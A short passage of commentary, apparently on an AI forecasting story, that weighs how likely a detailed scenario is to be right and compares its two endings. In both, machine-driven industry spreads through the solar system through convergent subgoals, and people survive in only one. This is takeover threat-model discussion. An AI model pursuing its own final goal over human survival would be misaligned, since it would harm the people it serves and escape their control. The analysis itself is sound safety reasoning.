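A detailed story of this kind is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made ten independent claims, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten were true would be about 11 per cent. Comparing the story's two endings is more useful. Industry grows enormously and spreads through the solar system in both, but people survive in only one. We would expect the growth either way because of convergent subgoals, but survival depends on the machines' final goal. The story has two endings because its writers could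 not say what that goal would be.
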